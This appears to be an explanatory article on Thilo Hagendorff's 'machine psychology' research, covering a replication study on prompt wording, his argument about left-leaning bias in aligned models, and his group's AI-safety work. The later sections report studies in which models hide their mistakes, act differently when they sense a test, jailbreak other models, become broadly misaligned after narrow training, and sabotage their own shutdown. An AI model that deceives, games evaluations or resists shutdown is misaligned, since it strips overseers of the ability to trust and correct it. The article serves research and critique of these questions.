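Hagendorff (2023) named the method and set out rules for it in *Machine Psychology*. He proposed that researchers treat language models as participants in psychology experiments and study how their answers change with the prompt, without looking inside the network. Researchers could use, for example, false-belief tests from developmental psychology and questionnaires from clinical psychology. He argued that ordinary benchmarks mainly help developers improve scores, while psychological experiments could reveal abilities and traits that benchmarks miss, including dangerous ones such as deceptiveness.

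His main rules for such experiments were:

- Write new test items, because a model may have seen published ones in training.
- Test many versions of each item, since a small change in wording can change the answer.
- Shuffle the answer options, because some models favour whatever comes last.
- Turn off the randomness in a model's output if others need to reproduce the exact result.
- Check long answers by hand.
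- Publish the code and data.

Hagendorff wrote the first version of the article alone. By 2024 he had seven co-authors: Ishita Dasgupta, Marcel Binz, Stephanie Chan, Andrew Lampinen, Jane Wang, Zeynep Akata and Eric Schulz. At least five of them had worked on experiments that the first version cites as examples. The article came out in *Science Advances* in 2026 as "Machine Psychology for Language Models", according to his university page, *Thilo Hagendorff*.

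The name "machine psychology" had caught on by then. *Narrative coherence in neural language models* credits it to Hagendorff and places its own experiments in the same line of research. *Attention heads of large language models* also describes a separate programme of the same name, by Johansson and colleagues, which draws on research into how animals and people learn from the consequences of their actions.

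Hagendorff's experiments suggest that new test items only partly prevent exposure to similar problems in training from affecting the results. If seven examples can teach a model to solve doubling problems, a model trained on a few of them may solve any number of reworded ones. In the deception study, GPT-4 wrote the variants of the stories and sorted the answers, although it was also one of the models being tested. Hagendorff had the stories and the sorting checked by hand, but a model from another developer would have been a better choice.

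### A replication study

Sensitivity to wording also lets researchers keep rephrasing a prompt until they get the result they want, since an experiment on a language model may take only minutes. Hagendorff had warned of this in 2023 and suggested that researchers register their plans in advance, though he doubted that many would.

He and two Stuttgart colleagues, Laurène Vaugrante of IRIS and Mathias Niepert of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later looked for signs of the problem. For their paper *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024), Vaugrante tested five published claims about how the wording of a prompt affects a model's reasoning. She used six models and 750 problems, which the team had picked by hand because the standard collections contain so many errors. In one collection, CommonsenseQA, 10.9 per cent of the questions had faulty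 punctuation.

Most of the effects disappeared in the replication. Adding "Let's think step by step" had improved accuracy by about 36 per cent on average in the original study, but the average improvement was now zero. Telling the model that it was an expert improved accuracy by 1 per cent, as did emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career", but neither gain was statistically significant. Models also did no worse when the prompt described the user as uneducated. Repeating the question did help, but only for Meta's two Llama models.

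The original paper on emotional appeals had advertised a relative improvement of 115 per cent, but Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from the paper's own figures that the average improvement was 2.58 per cent. The original researchers had tried eleven phrases and emphasised the results of the best one.

The other failures are harder to interpret, because the replication used different problems and mostly newer models. Many newer models reason step by step without being told to, so the instruction may have worked in 2022 and become redundant by 2024, as Vaugrante and colleagues also suspect. In Hagendorff's deception study, a similar instruction had raised GPT-4's score in the complex room stories from 12 to 70 per cent. Some individual comparisons were also too small to be informative. Even one model's gain of 8.67 percentage points on one set of problems was not statistically significant.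 The averages across all models are better evidence.

The replication study gives good evidence that researchers in this field report their results selectively. It tested ways of wording a prompt rather than the experiments on intuition or deception, so it doesn't show whether those findings would replicate.

Repeating these experiments exactly is difficult, because companies change their models without saying what they changed. Researchers could use open models, which anyone can download and keep. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that findings from smaller open models won't always apply to the largest commercial ones.

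### Human words for machines

Critics also object to using words like "intuition" and "deception" for machines at all. *Statistics is not measurement* argues that people notice what seems human about language models and tend to ignore what doesn't, which misleads them about what the models can do.

Hagendorff anticipated this objection in 2023 and answered it with a distinction from ethnography. A "thin" description of a model covers only what happens inside the network, while a "thick" one adds psychological terms. He argues that thick descriptions explain patterns in a model's behaviour that thin ones can't. He adds that people also describe each other in psychological terms, even though a word like "belief" doesn't correspond to a specific set of active brain cells either.

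That is a reasonable defence of using the words, but it doesn't show that a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. The bat problem is useful in psychology because people who solve such problems also tend to reason well on other tasks. Davinci-003 learned to solve them from seven examples, and Hagendorff and colleagues didn't test whether this made it better at other kinds of reasoning.

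Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, compared models with people on a much larger scale, giving 50 models 258 experiments that other researchers had already run on people. Newer and larger models came closer to human answers. On text problems, the best model's answers accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93 per cent when the researchers used one half of the human participants to predict the other half. A model that gives a typical human answer in one experiment may therefore behave quite differently from people in another.

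## The Stuttgart group's work on AI safety

Hagendorff's group changed its name from "Ethics of Generative AI" to "AI Safety" between August 2025 and January 2026. He still appeared under the old name on 13 August 2025 at *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), a Science Media Center Germany press briefing on whether language models can lead to general AI. By 14 January 2026 the university was using the new name in *IRIS Research Featured in the Media* (2026), a notice about his media appearances. A university page about a December 2024 podcast also has the new name, but the university may well have edited it later. The reason for the change is not public.

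When the group still had its old name, the University of Stuttgart already listed "AI safety and alignment" among the group's interests, alongside ethics and the effects of AI on society.

On 2 February 2026, the University of Stuttgart announced that Hagendorff had received two grants for AI safety research (*IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety*, 2026). The grants come from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences, two American philanthropic organisations. Hagendorff is to use them to study deceptive behaviour in AI agents and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The announcement did not include the amounts or end dates.

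Two doctoral researchers work on these subjects. Lucas Florin, a computer scientist who used to develop public health software, studies deception in AI agents, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Lucas Florin* page. Kieron Kretschmar works on a project called "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models", according to the university's *Kieron Kretschmar* page. The Hawthorne effect is people's tendency to behave differently when they know they are being watched. Schmidt Sciences lists the project in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, so Coefficient Giving presumably pays for the work on deception. Laurène Vaugrante, who ran the replication study, is also a doctoral candidate in the group.

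The university lists the original, state-funded project as running from January 2023 to December 2026, one year less than it had announced for each IRIS3D group. It lists no successor project. Hagendorff's staff page now names the two foundations as the group's funders, so the group may be able to continue with their money.

### Must an aligned model lean left?

Hagendorff has also kept writing as an ethicist. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) starts from the common view that an aligned model should be helpful, harmless and honest. He argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that researchers who call this lean a defect are therefore arguing against alignment itself.

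The argument has five steps:

1. Aligned language models lean left.
2. The lean comes from alignment training, not from the text that models learn from first.
3. Avoiding harm is a goal that fits left-wing politics better than right-wing politics.
4. Honest answers contradict the right more often than the left.
5. Political neutrality would mean indifference to harm, so developers should not aim for it.

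The evidence for a left-wing lean comes largely from political questionnaires. In *Large Means Left*, for example, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a voter's opinions with party positions. They found that models favoured left-leaning parties, especially larger models, and that the language of the prompt affected the result. Hagendorff concedes that many such studies have poor methods and that models' answers vary with topic and wording, but he relies on the "sheer number of papers" that agree. A large number of papers doesn't make up for a flaw they share, and a year earlier he had made a similar complaint about papers on AI risks. The lean is still probably real, because researchers have also found it with other methods, such as asking models to summarise news articles or rate the credibility of news outlets.

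The cause of the left-wing lean is much less certain. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also describes this lean in every model tested, but traces it to training data, much of which comes from Western sources online, and cites the small differences between models as support. Those small differences could also result from companies using similar alignment methods. A bigger problem for Hagendorff is that he himself cites studies that found a liberal lean in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 without this kind of alignment training.

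Even if alignment training adds to the lean, the cause may be the human ratings used in training rather than the goals of harmlessness and honesty. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) warns that such data can carry the raters' own values. Different raters might then produce a different lean, so the current one would be common but not inevitable.

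Hagendorff draws on psychology and political science to connect the left with avoiding harm. He cites findings that people on the left score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and that Machiavellianism is more common on the right. Left-wing governments tend to spend less on the military and reduce inequality, and in the United States liberal state policies are associated with longer lives. Most of these findings are correlations, and he cites none that favour the right. Average differences in personality also don't show whose policies do less harm.

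Both sides also appeal to harm. People who oppose abortion or want longer prison sentences usually believe they are protecting somebody. And *The Hidden Bias* places the models on the left on both economic and social questions, although a model can't infer from a rule against harmful answers whether a higher minimum wage helps poor workers.

Hagendorff has better support in the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. AI companies' guidelines concentrate on harm and fairness and don't tell models to honour authority or tradition. But this only shows that the companies left those values out, and they could add them. Hagendorff would answer that a model which deferred to tradition would sometimes have to be less harmless "in the liberal sense". That is true, but the two sides disagree about whether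 the liberal sense of harm is the right one.

The argument from honesty is stronger but narrower. A truthful model has to accept the evidence on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. Hagendorff cites the 2024 research on truth and political bias, which found that training for truthfulness increased the left-wing lean. But in the same research, ordinary reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, already gave higher scores to left-wing statements, so truthfulness can't be the whole explanation. An honest model also has to contradict false claims popular with parts of the left, such as the claim by some environmentalists that approved genetically modified food is dangerous. Many political disputes, such as those over taxes or conscription, are mainly about priorities.

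The last step of Hagendorff's argument treats neutrality as moral relativism, but a teacher can forbid racist abuse in class without telling pupils how to vote. Meta has said it wants its Llama models to explain both sides of contentious issues, and Hagendorff presents this as conflicting with alignment. But explaining both sides of a tax dispute harms nobody and serves helpfulness, the goal he leaves out of his argument. He also grants in passing that developers might approximate neutrality.

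A weaker claim holds despite these objections. Developers can't align a model without choosing some values, and a model that accepts climate science will score as left-wing on any test that counts this as a left-wing position. But this doesn't make a general left-wing lean inevitable. Hagendorff's conclusion, like his work on speciesism, will mostly persuade people who already share his moral standard.

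### Models that notice tests or hide mistakes

Evaluation awareness matters because developers use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If models behaved well only when they recognised a test, the results would be a poor guide to how they treat real users. Amelie Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reached a fairly reassuring conclusion in their 2026 paper "Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour", which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, selected as a spotlight.

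*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), an earlier paper, had given more cause for concern. The researchers identified patterns of activity in open models that go with awareness of a test, then strengthened or weakened them. This significantly changed how often models complied with harmful requests and conformed to stereotypes. The size and direction of the effect differed between models, so awareness made some safer and others less safe. A small effect in one group of models is therefore a poor guide to the next model, and developers would have to check each one.

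Florin, Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and Hagendorff took up the other subject of the new grants in a 2026 preprint, "Deception by Omission: Language Models Knowingly Hide Their Mistakes". The word "knowingly" makes this a bolder claim than those in Hagendorff's burglar study, in which he avoided attributing intentions to models. Knowledge is also the hardest part of the claim to establish, because a model that doesn't mention an error may not have noticed it.

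Hagendorff's staff page lists two further studies from 2026 on what models do without detailed human direction. With Erik Derner and Nuria Oliver, he reported in *Nature Communications* that large reasoning models can, on their own, jailbreak other models, or get them to break their safety rules. With Knecht, Schaller and Christopher Summerfield, he studied whether AI agents in groups sabotage their own shutdown.

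### Models that describe themselves as harmful

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a developer trains a model further on narrow harmful data. A model that has learned to write insecure code may, for example, start to insult people or recommend crimes. Hagendorff's group had observed the effect in an earlier study with Francesca Carlon and Maluna Menke, in which models they had trained to deceive also became toxic.

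Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked whether such models can report how training has changed them. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). They trained one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then tried to realign the same copies by training them on correct answers or secure code.

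At each stage they measured three things:

- **Harmfulness:** The models answered 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and only the most harmful answer counted.
- **Intentions:** The models chose between a good and a bad course of action in imagined situations, such as whether to avoid harm or accept it if it served their goals.
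- **Self-assessment:** The models stated whether they were, for instance, good or evil, or honest or dishonest. They did this in four ways, one of which was to answer an unrelated question in whichever of two languages stood for the trait that applied to them.

The researchers converted all three measures to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original models scored close to 0 on each. The table shows the averages after each round of training.

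| Last training data | Harmfulness | Intentions | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models described themselves as worse after the harmful training and better after the repair, although the prompts contained no examples of their behaviour. Across 15 versions, the correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that developers could ask models about themselves during training and use the answers as a warning sign. They add that this can't replace behavioural tests, since a model capable of deception might lie.

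Another reason for caution is that, after the repair, the trivia models in the table rated themselves at only 0.14 when their harmfulness was still 0.43. The full version's harmfulness had fallen from 0.80 to 0.18, so the two smaller ones must still have averaged about 0.55. A developer who trusted the models' self-descriptions would have thought the repair had worked. The correlation of 0.79 does not reflect this gap because it is a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models' scores. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers and the self-assessment is an average, but the worst answers are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

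It is also unclear whether the trivia models were describing themselves at all. They had just learned to answer questions wrongly. When asked whether it is good or evil, such a model may say "evil" because that is the wrong answer, as "Rome" is to a question about the capital of France. The results of a moral questionnaire fit this reading, because the trivia models tended to move towards the opposite of the original models' values. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without real introspection. They think the return to normal after the repair counts against this, but training on correct answers would also reverse a habit of answering wrongly.

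This problem doesn't affect the code models, since nobody had trained them to answer questions wrongly. Their self-assessment score of 0.36 was close to their harmfulness score of 0.39, which looks like better evidence. However, they often produced random output, such as pieces of code, and the researchers scored ambiguous answers as a neutral 0.5 in two of the four self-assessment tests, so confusion alone would have raised their scores. Confusion can't explain everything, because the full code model scored 0.66 on good versus evil, above the midpoint. This is the study's best sign that a model can notice a change in itself, though it comes from one model on one question.

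GPT-4.1 also scored how harmful the answers were, so the judge was the original version of one of the tested models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff have since written a paper on how much the design of such AI judges matters.

### Public statements on benefits and risks

In his interview with Marketplace on 5 August 2024, Hagendorff again called it speculative that AI systems might deceive the people testing them, but he thought models already met one condition for doing so, a conceptual understanding of how to deceive. He also thought deception "might occur in the wild", since users can always instruct a chatbot to deceive and a model might do so by itself. By then, newer models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were starting to handle the complex burglar stories that GPT-4 had failed to handle.

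His most optimistic statement comes from the university's podcast of 12 December 2024, headlined *AI systems have the potential to change our lives to the better*, apparently a quotation from him. The conversation also covered bias, transparency and the difficulty of aligning AI with human values.

Since then, journalists have mostly consulted him about AI risks. In January 2026, the university reported that he had contributed to a *Tagesspiegel* article on ways of manipulating AI systems and a *ZEIT* article on AI risks. An exception was a Tagesschau report in April 2026 on whether students can still manage without tools like ChatGPT, which the university noted in *Dr. Thilo Hagendorff Featured in Baden-Württemberg News on AI in Higher Education* (2026).

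In an interview with the Stuttgarter Zeitung on 13 October 2026, *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), he discussed the shutdown study. The headline quotes him as saying that AI agents "sabotage their own shutdown and speak of murder". The sabotage is more important than the talk of murder. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories that treat switching off a thinking machine as murder, so an agent may use the word without wishing to survive.
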